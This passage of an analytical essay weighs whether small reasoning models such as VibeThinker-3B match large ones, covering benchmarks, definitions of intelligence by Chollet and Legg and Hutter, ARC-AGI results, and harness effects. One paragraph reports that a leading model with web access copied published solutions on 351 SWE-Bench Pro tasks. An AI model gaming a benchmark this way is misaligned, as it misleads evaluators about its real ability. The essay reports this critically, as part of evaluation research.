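1. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem. For each, it lists the final answer and five claims that the solution depends on.
2. The same model tries to confirm or refute each claim.
3. Each solution gets a reliability score, which is the share of its claims that survive, raised to the fifth power.
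4. The reliability scores of solutions with the same answer are summed, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The fifth power penalizes doubtful claims heavily. A solution with all five claims intact scores 1, one with four scores 0.33, and one with three scores 0.08. If three solutions agree on an answer but each has one doubtful claim, their scores total 0.98, so their answer loses to that of a single solution with no doubtful claims, though it would win a simple majority vote.

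This removed about half of the model's errors on the 2026 AIME and 57% of those on the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT), where the score rose from 89.3 to 95.4. It removed 18% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and only 9% on GPQA-Diamond. The small gain on GPQA-Diamond is what you'd expect if the model was missing facts, since checking can't supply a fact the model never learned. The published results do not include a plain majority vote over the same 32 solutions, so the claim checking may account for only part of the gains.

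Judging by active parameters, generating 32 solutions with VibeThinker-3B takes about as much computation as generating 2.4 solutions of the same length with GLM-5, which activates 40 billion parameters per token. Checking the solutions adds to that. VibeThinker-3B's 97.1 on the AIME used 32 attempts, whereas GLM-5's 95.8 used one, so the small model's single-attempt score of 94.3 is the fairer comparison.

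### The scores and the Compression-Coverage Hypothesis

These are single-attempt scores from Xu and colleagues:

| Test | VibeThinker-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion) | GLM-5 (744 billion) | Gemini 3 Pro (size unpublished) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 95.8 | 91.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 48.7 | 78.3 | 82.5 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | 62.0 | 80.8 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
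| OJBench (harder programming) | 38.6 | 23.5 | 48.4 | 55.0 | 58.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 70.2 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 91.9 |

The scores for competing models come from other reports, so they may have been graded differently. Weibo's team graded mathematics with a symbolic checker and a language model judge, because some IMO-AnswerBench answers take forms that a program can't match reliably. I wouldn't read much into differences of two or three points.

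The team also tested the model on eight LeetCode programming contests from April and May 2026, whose problems were less likely to be in the training data because they were so recent. The model made four attempts at each of 32 problems, and 123 of the 128 submissions passed every hidden test. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* mistakenly counts the 128 submissions as separate problems. Four of the five failures came in one contest where seven of the other models also passed 12 of 16 submissions, so most of the failures were probably attempts at a single hard problem.

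This is good evidence that the model can solve fresh problems of a familiar kind. The ranking is harder to trust, because GPT-5.2 passed 122 submissions and GLM-5 only 98, although GLM-5 is clearly ahead of VibeThinker-3B on both coding tests in the table. The other models' contest results appear to come from LeetCode's public leaderboard, and some of those models may have run with less reasoning effort.

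Xu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis to explain the overall pattern. They argue that reasoning about checkable problems uses the same few moves: trying an approach, testing it against the constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. A model can store these moves once and reuse them, so they fit in few parameters. Facts have much less in common. Knowing the capital of Peru doesn't help a model remember the boiling point of ethanol, so broad coverage of facts needs many parameters. Under the hypothesis, general-purpose competence, such as coping with rare situations, also needs many parameters.

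Their claim is more modest than some of the coverage suggests. They describe reasoning and knowledge as "only partially coupled" rather than independent, and Xu and colleagues present small models as a complement to large ones.

### Testing the hypothesis on the paper's own scores

If only knowledge needed size, VibeThinker-3B should trail the best large models on GPQA-Diamond and roughly match them on reasoning tests. This pattern holds against large models from 2025. VibeThinker-3B beats the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, by 5 points on OJBench and trails it by 11 on GPQA-Diamond. The gaps between VibeThinker-3B and Qwen3-235B are nearly the same.

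The pattern disappears against stronger models. VibeThinker-3B trails GLM-5 by 15.8 points on GPQA-Diamond and 16.4 on OJBench, and it trails Gemini 3 Pro by 21.7 and 20.2. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but these gaps don't suggest that the small model's weakness is mainly in knowledge. This doesn't show on the AIME because all the leading models score close to the maximum. The HMMT problems leave a little more room, and VibeThinker-3B gets 10.7% of them wrong, compared with 2.1% for GLM-5.

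Hard programming problems may well depend on knowing obscure algorithms, which would make OJBench partly a test of knowledge. But if defenders of the hypothesis can attribute any shortfall on a reasoning test to missing knowledge after seeing the result, the hypothesis predicts very little. A more mundane explanation also fits the scores. Post-training improved quickly between 2025 and 2026 for models of every size, so a small model from 2026 can match a large one from 2025 without matching the large models of its own year.

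The claim that knowledge needs size also has problems. Qwen3.5-4B is only a third larger than VibeThinker-3B, yet it scores 6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond. It also narrowly beats GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters and scores 75.0. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, scores 41.7. Models of nearly the same size can therefore differ by more than 30 points on the test that is supposed to show the benefit of size.

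GPQA-Diamond, the paper's only knowledge test, is a poor measure of stored facts because its questions are multiple-choice and require a good deal of reasoning. SimpleQA would measure factual knowledge more directly. VibeThinker-3B is also built on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which Alibaba specialised for programming, so it may know less science than a general model of its size could. Storing facts surely takes some parameters, and researchers have measured how many bits of knowledge a parameter can hold, but the GPQA-Diamond scores can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training data.

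The most useful missing experiment would apply Weibo's recipe to a larger base model. If a 30-billion-parameter version did no better on OJBench, that would be strong evidence that reasoning needs few parameters. The closest available comparison is between VibeThinker-1.5B and VibeThinker-3B, which scored 74.4 and 91.4 on the 2025 AIME, but their training differed as well as their size. Larger models in the same family generally seem better at more than recall. Goedecke's *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* mentions that they produce more elegant solutions and stay coherent for longer while using tools. Controlled experiments that try to separate reasoning from knowledge are a better guide than either comparison.

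### What users found and how the developers replied

Soon after the model's release, users began running small, informal tests on tasks that the paper doesn't cover. On WeiboAI's Hugging Face page for the model, one user reported excellent results on new mathematics and programming problems. One was to count the functions on eight elements that satisfy f(f(x)) = f(x) and leave exactly three elements in place. These problems were short and self-contained, with definite answers, much like those the model was trained on.

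Results outside that area were mostly poor. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, one user tried the model on a set of security bugs that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had discovered, and it found none of them. Another asked for a drawing of a pelican in SVG, a format that describes images in code, and got a rectangle and a black circle. A third had some success using it to review source code for security problems, but had to work around its trouble with structured output.

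The bug hunt result is hard to interpret because finding a bug in a large program takes searching through many files as well as reasoning, and the model has no training in using tools. The common feature of the tests it does well on may be that a program can check the answers, and Weibo trained it on answers checked this way. It scored 93.4 on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, slightly above DeepSeek V3.2's 92.6. This fits that reading, since obeying instructions about format is neither mathematics nor code. The results could mean that 3 billion parameters are enough for reasoning in general, or only for skill at the kinds of problem in the training.

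The developers have been fairly open about the model's limits. When a user complained that it often stopped before finishing, WeiboAI replied that the hardest problems may need a limit of 60,000 to 100,000 tokens. For each token, the model stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for two attention heads in each of its 36 layers, or about 37 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. A solution of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 3.7 GB on top of the 6 GB for the weights, which matters on a laptop. In another reply, WeiboAI explained that the team had concentrated on single questions. It confirmed a fault in how the model handles longer conversations and promised to fix it.

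Another user asked why the model introduced itself as DeepSeek. The developers answered that some of the mathematics data came from open online collections of mixed origin. WeiboAI says that all its sources were public and that the team removed material overlapping with the tests. It has not released the data or the reinforcement-learning code, or said when it will. Without the data, outsiders can't check how closely the training problems resemble the test problems. The team's published filter looks for matching runs of words, so it would miss a reworded problem.

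The same difficulty arises with a puzzle on Hacker News. Someone puts a strawberry in a cup, turns the cup upside down on a table, then lifts the cup and puts it in the microwave. One user found that a 1.9 GB version of VibeThinker-3B gave the correct answer, that the strawberry was still on the table, while the small models they had tried before had always failed. Another user wondered whether it had learned common sense or just this puzzle, and suggested a variant in which the upturned cup stands on a saucer and both go into the microwave. The strawberry then ends up in the microwave, but a model that had only learned the original puzzle would still place it on the table.

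## The view that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills

The doubt about the strawberry puzzle applies to any test that a model may have practised for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that a developer can give a system any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so high skill is not evidence of intelligence. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks.

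Chess shows why people find this view counterintuitive. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, probably using abilities that would also help in learning other things. A chess program may have no such abilities. Chollet attributes intelligence to the process that produces a skill, and calls the result a "skill program". In his view, the intelligence behind a chess engine belongs to the programmers who wrote it, and the engine is their product.

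### Chollet's formula

In simplified form, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet defines the last three terms using the shortest program that could do the task well enough. He expresses each one as an amount of information relative to that program's length.

- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that would still be missing if you had the system's starting knowledge and the simplest rule that fits the training examples. If that rule also works in the test, the difficulty is zero.
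- Priors are the share of the program that the system's starting knowledge already supplies.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning, added up over every step. A slow learner runs up a higher total, because a repeated lesson still counts as new until the system absorbs it.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4 and the second needs 1.9. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 1 for the first system and 0.25 for the second, so the first gets four times the credit for the same skill. A system's intelligence is the average of this credit over many tasks, weighted by how much people value them.

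Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real model, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet offered it as a guide for research and test design, and did not claim it was the only correct definition.

Chollet's measure of intelligence doesn't include parameter count. It counts only task-relevant knowledge as priors, so storing unrelated facts barely lowers a huge model's score. Chollet also left out computation and energy, though he suggested that other researchers might add them.

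### Legg and Hutter's measure of success everywhere

Twelve years earlier, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had proposed scoring a system by how well it does across every environment a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
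- μ is one environment, such as a game, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 more bits to describe than another counts 1/1,024 as much. Some such weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

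Legg and Hutter, like Chollet, wanted to exclude narrow skill. They point out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still play well if someone changed the rules, while IBM's Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. But they measure the reward an agent collects, not how it acquired its ability. An agent with the solutions built in scores at least as well as one that has to work them out, and it scores higher only if the other agent loses reward while learning.

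They also place no limit on the agent's size or internal workings. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) gives the top score to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, and notes that the measure can't evaluate real agents directly. K has the same problem as Chollet's shortest programs, so any practical test has to approximate it.

Chollet objects to a single scale of intelligence for all possible minds. He thinks that people can assess intelligence only over a stated range of tasks, and that tasks relevant to humans are the only range they can currently assess meaningfully.

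### Krakauer on doing more with less

Of these researchers, David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the strongest reason to care about a model's size. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes doing "more with more" from doing "more with less". A calculator has many efficient procedures for arithmetic but can't adapt any of them to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician is often poor at arithmetic, yet can explain many things with a few ideas, such as the inverse square law, which applies to gravity, electric charge and sound.

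Krakauer and colleagues accept that language models have impressive capabilities but regard the models as closer to a vast collection of calculators. They want evidence that a model has found compact internal concepts and reuses them across different problems. Test scores alone can't provide this evidence. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer adds that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean correlations between abilities rather than the number of abilities, and he looks for such correlations in models' scores.

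Krakauer and colleagues look for economy in the ideas a model uses. A small model is economical in its parameters, but it could in principle still be a small collection of unrelated tricks. Krakauer and colleagues also count energy as part of intelligence, but Chollet's formula leaves energy out.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Nobody can compute Chollet's formula, so he designed a test to approximate it. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1) consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle has about three examples of an input grid and the output that a hidden rule produces from it. The test-taker works out the rule and draws the output for a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to move one shape until it touches another.

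The puzzles draw only on knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate, such as objects, counting and basic geometry, and contain no words or cultural symbols. Every puzzle has its own rule, and some are kept secret so that developers can't train on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

For years large language models did badly on the original ARC-AGI benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, even GPT-4.5 scored only about 10%, and Chollet took this as evidence that greater size was mostly adding memorised skill. Models that reason at length did much better, and Chollet and colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025.

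ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize organisation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach that goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes, which makes this test the closest of the three to Chollet's idea of experience. At launch, people could solve every game, while the best models scored under 1%.

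| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – |
| About June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.1% | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

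Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The Opus 4.5 score comes from ARC Prize (2025), the Opus 4.8 scores from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and the o3 score from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's standard-setup score for GPT-6.2. Both GPT-6 scores on ARC-AGI-3 and both GPT-6.2 scores are for the version called Astra.

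In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the adapted setup the first Astra model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

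This result is striking for anyone who accepts Chollet's definition, but the denominator of his formula includes relevant knowledge from training as well as actions in the game. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, a forum thread, quotes a Fast Company article in which an interviewee calls the laboratories' earlier gains on ARC-AGI-2 "preemptive brute forcing", because developers tried to guess every possible task in advance. Chollet said in the article that he expected the same to happen with ARC-AGI-3, though it would be harder and more expensive. Keeping the test games secret rules out memorised solutions, but Astra could still have practised on similar games. Outsiders can't tell how much it did, because OpenAI hasn't published its training data.

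A model that solves a puzzle may not have learned its rule well enough to use it elsewhere. *PotARCin* (2026) tests this with several closely related applications of the same rule. It also clarifies that "skill acquisition" here means working out a rule from the examples in a single puzzle. A language model can do that without changing its parameters.

By Krakauer's standard, Astra looks less efficient. ARC Prize estimated that a person's brain uses about 0.07 cents' worth of electricity per game. Astra's runs cost at least $17,000 for the full set of games, though that figure includes much more than electricity.

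### The Tiny Recursive Model

In October 2025, the opposite extreme of size attracted a lot of attention. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, described a network with 7 million parameters and only two layers that beat some very large language models on ARC-AGI. This Tiny Recursive Model reads no general text. Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, trained it from scratch on puzzles, and it works by revising an answer again and again:

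1. The network starts with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer and a scratch memory, all stored as lists of numbers.
2. It updates the memory six times, then uses the memory to revise the guess.
3. It does this three times to complete one improvement step, which is like passing the data through 42 layers.
4. It takes up to 16 improvement steps, carrying the guess and the memory forward. During training, the algorithm compares the guess with the right answer after each step and adjusts the parameters.

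To get more out of a small dataset, Jolicoeur-Martineau made about 1,000 variants of each ARC puzzle by swapping colours and by rotating, flipping or shifting the grids. Training took about three days on four H100 chips. At test time, the model answers 1,000 variants of a puzzle, and the most common answers become its final ones.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
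| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | unpublished | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4, with reasoning | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The figure of 7 million leaves out most of the numbers the model learns. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives every variant of every puzzle its own label, a list of 512 learned numbers. The ARC-AGI-1 data has 800 puzzles, plus 160 from a related collection, so the labels could add about 490 million numbers. The 7 million must therefore cover only the network that all the puzzles share.

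Those labels are essential. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a public version of the model that scored 40% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. When they replaced each puzzle's label with a blank or random one, the score dropped to zero. They suggest that a label may act as a key to a small program for that puzzle, which the shared network then runs.

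The model can only have a useful label for a puzzle if it has trained on that puzzle's examples. *How to Train Your HRM*, which covers the 27-million-parameter design that the Tiny Recursive Model simplifies, explains that such models have to train on the evaluation tasks because each one has a new rule. This is fair, because every test-taker gets to see the examples. Unlike a person, though, the model needs more training before it can solve a new puzzle.

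Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that the vote over 1,000 variants accounted for 10.75 of the 40 points. The repeated revision that gives the model its name mattered little, since the model already scored 38.25% after the first round.

Size still matters. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that a four-layer version scored 79.5% on hard Sudoku puzzles, against 87.4% for the two-layer one, and blamed overfitting, which happens when a network fits its training examples too closely to generalise. But there were only 1,000 training puzzles, so the result is about the best size for very little data. Grok 4 was far ahead on ARC at the time, and by November 2026 the leading general models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

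The model is also not generally intelligent. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku, mazes and ARC, and the design that scored 87.4% on Sudoku scored zero on mazes. On Chollet's view, the interesting result is that training on about a thousand puzzles was enough to reach roughly 40% on ARC. This is efficient learning over a very narrow range of tasks, with help from a person who knew that swapping colours or rotating a grid usually leaves the puzzle's rule unchanged.

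### What this view implies about size

Using few parameters and learning from little experience are different kinds of efficiency, and Chollet's formula includes only the second. VibeThinker-3B has few parameters, but it learned from a great many solutions by stronger models. On Chollet's view, its AIME score shows how much skill fits into 3 billion parameters but is little evidence of how quickly the model could learn an unfamiliar kind of task.

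If Gwern's proposal for a huge network trained on little data worked, the resulting model could be highly intelligent in Chollet's sense but far too big for a laptop. So someone who accepts his definition has no particular reason to expect the most intelligent model to be small.

Models with few parameters have made good progress on the ARC puzzles. ARC Prize lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B at 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in August 2026, higher than Claude Opus 4.5 scored eight months earlier. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have been harder for lighter models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.8%.

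The lighter models may just be some months behind, rather than too small to learn by exploration. GPT-5.6 had much the same pattern in July, at 92.5% and 7.8%, and OpenAI's next generation nearly completed the games two months later. The lighter models' developers haven't published enough about size and training to show which explanation is right.

### Why users might not care how a model learned

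Someone who wants a program debugged has little reason to care whether the model learned debugging from ten examples or ten million. Chollet largely concedes this, and considers skill at a task the right measure when a system is needed only for that task as specified. His definition matters when the task changes or when a situation arises that the developers didn't plan for.

How often users ask for something developers did not anticipate is an empirical question. If developers can anticipate nearly everything people ask for, training the model on those tasks in advance will serve users well, even if it learns inefficiently. A model that learns slowly costs its developer more to train, but users only interact with the finished model. For users with unusual problems, however, a high score on common tasks is a poor guide to how well the model will do.

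After GPT-6 Astra's results in September 2026, Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that Chollet considered progress twice as fast as he had predicted and now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. His organisation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Chollet doesn't appear to think Astra is AGI yet. In an analysis he reviewed before publication, ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not call the model AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where nobody has set the goal in advance.

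## The view that what counts is what the whole system can do

On this view, capability belongs to the whole system, and the weights are only one input. Someone who wants a program debugged may not care how a model learned to debug, or even whether the ability is in the model at all. Some of it could come from a search tool, the instructions, the software that reruns failed tests, or the time the model has to think. With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the set-up, and it isn't obvious that either score measures the model's real intelligence.

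*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) makes this case for agents, models that use tools to work through a task. The harness determines what text the model sees, how its tool requests are read, when it retries and when it stops, yet published scores usually name only the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 2 to 4 point gains that researchers often present as a meaningful advance in models.

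Flaws in the test may explain some of that gap. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the test's 731 tasks. They also report that one leading model with internet access copied the published solution in 351 of the tasks it solved. A harness that makes browsing easier could raise the score without making the system better at programming.

### Competence and performance

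Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does (Firestone, 2020, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*). A system can therefore know more than its behavior shows. Babies know something about gravity, since they stare longer, as if surprised, when an object in a puppet show floats without support. They still drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, because their motor control is poor.

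Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with human parents and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Raw intelligence is roughly competence in this sense, and practical capability is performance. The analogy works well when a harness only removes an obstacle, for instance by accepting a tool request with a misplaced comma. It works less well when the harness adds something, because the puppet show taught the babies nothing about gravity, whereas a search engine gives a model facts it may never have learned.

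Harding and Sharadin propose a definition that deals with this more explicitly in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". They define the model as the function that scores every possible next token. They treat everything else as a background condition, including the harness and the rule for picking a token from the scores. Whether a model can do something may then depend on which conditions the evaluator chooses.

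Harding and Sharadin consider this boundary largely a matter of convention. In their view, a feature held fixed in every evaluation can sensibly count as part of the model, and a sufficiently complex harness may create a new model. A company that only uses Claude through Claude Code could reasonably treat the two as one thing, but a researcher who swaps harnesses could not. Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to write malware using a model that can't write it by itself.

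### Reasoning can bring out facts that repeated attempts miss

Even recalling a fact can depend on conditions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They gave the models 1,000 questions from each of two tests of factual recall, without web access. Most questions were simple, such as what year someone entered a hall of fame, so there was little to reason about.

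For each question they drew up to 100 answers and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. The advantage from reasoning persisted as k grew, and it often widened. On the test SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k at some values of k. If reasoning only made likely answers more likely, its advantage should have shrunk as k grew, because the model without reasoning would eventually have produced the same answers.

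Two experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash help explain this. In one, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Single-attempt accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with real reasoning. The model apparently uses the extra tokens for computation, regardless of their content. But more filler helped only up to about 2,048 tokens, after which results declined, and over repeated attempts it never fully matched real reasoning.

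In the other experiment, the researchers extracted the facts that the model recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model answered incorrectly. It answered correctly when given a list of the earlier kings, but named the seventh king when given meaningless text of similar length.

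Recalling facts this way can also mislead the model. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of reasoning traces with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question.

Gekhman and colleagues found that the weaker models gained most, and concluded that these models had more knowledge they couldn't reach. I'd be cautious about that conclusion, since they tested only three models and measured gain relative to the score without reasoning. By that measure, a rise from 10% to 20% counts as twice the gain of a rise from 40% to 60%, although it is half as many points.

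Defenders of raw intelligence can also cite this result as support, because every fact came from the weights. But the result shows that asking a model a question directly, even 100 times, does not always reveal everything it knows.

### When thinking longer can replace a larger model

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* summarises 2024 research by Snell and colleagues, which found that extra computation while answering can make up for fewer parameters. On hard reasoning tasks, a smaller model given k times the computation could match a model with k times the parameters. Accuracy rose by about the same number of points with each doubling of the reasoning tokens, up to a limit that depended on the task. Using a smaller model this way can save money if hard questions are rare, because a large model costs more to run on the easy ones too.

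Extra attempts can make up for a smaller model's size, but only if each attempt has a reasonable chance of success. Suppose a small model has a tenth of a large model's active parameters, so that it can make ten attempts with the compute the large model uses for one. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The small model would beat a large one that succeeds half the time. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is only about 1%.

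The system reaches the 65% only if it can recognise a right answer among its ten attempts, as it can with a program that checks them. If it chooses at random, it is right 10% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore predicts that a smaller model with more thinking time will do best on hard problems with verifiable answers. A better base model may do better on open-ended tasks, where the system has no easy way to identify the best attempt. A larger model may also gain more from the same thinking time, because it can produce better answers and judge them more accurately.

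Longer reasoning helps more on some tasks than on others. *GIM* (2026) treats each combination of a model and a thinking level as a separate test-taker and places them all on one ability scale. Moving from low to medium thinking added 0.42 on spatial and intuitive tasks and 0.37 on quantitative ones, but only 0.17 on constraint-satisfaction tasks.

Past some point, more reasoning can make a model's answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks the cases in which further reasoning changes an answer for better or worse. The gain from additional reasoning shrinks and eventually becomes negative, as the model abandons correct answers. The cost keeps rising with length, so 8,000 tokens cost 16 times as much as 500.

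### One model in several harnesses

Dan and colleagues tested how much a harness matters by running three models with downloadable weights in each of three harnesses, on all 642 tasks in their repaired benchmark. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives a model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such time limit.

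| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points | Hard tasks solved, out of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 | 43, 44, 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 45, 41, 45 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 | 29, 21, 32 |

The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the choice of model 2.7%, and the task 32%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. The harness had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

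These spreads are small partly because the test is easy. A model that solves 96% of the tasks has little room to improve in any harness. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a difference of 22 percentage points.

Other tests show larger effects. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of work. One harness let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third made the model write a plan before it started. With three attempts at each of 139 questions, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6.

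The 28-point gap excludes attempts that a software fault interrupted, and counting those as failures halves it to 14. The plain thinking-and-acting harness, which did worst for Opus on these questions, also had a different web browsing tool from the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning. Starace had also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, and a harness that makes a model plan may matter much less when the model would have planned anyway.

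*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites an even larger effect. Zhao and colleagues compared six harnesses and three lightweight coding models on 100 programming tasks and found that one model's success rate differed by up to 44 points between harnesses.

Small samples exaggerate such differences. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score on simulated customer service by 0.267, which is only four tasks out of 15. Running each task only once added noise of about 0.133, or two tasks.

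### Ceiling and floor

A system that can do a task may not do it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's ceiling, the hardest things it can do at least sometimes, from its floor, the things it can do reliably. Most benchmarks measure the ceiling. To measure the floor, the Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

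The five best of 18 models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and could succeed on every family when given four tries. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest model scored 80 points lower on consistent success than it did when given four tries.

These rates don't apply to easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. Even so, the two ways of scoring lead to different conclusions about the best models. Judged by the ceiling, they have the competence for every family, but they lack some of these capabilities by Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires reliable success.

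The floor matters more as tasks get longer. A 20-step job in which each step has an independent 97% chance of success will succeed only 54% of the time if nothing catches mistakes. A good harness can raise this rate by testing each step and retrying those that fail, much as claim checking raised VibeThinker-3B's mathematics scores. Kelly and colleagues left out tools and harnesses so that the results would reflect the models, and a complete system might do better.

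Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, than with text and symbols. A model that has misread a picture can reason about it for a long time without detecting the error.

### Tasks that no program can check

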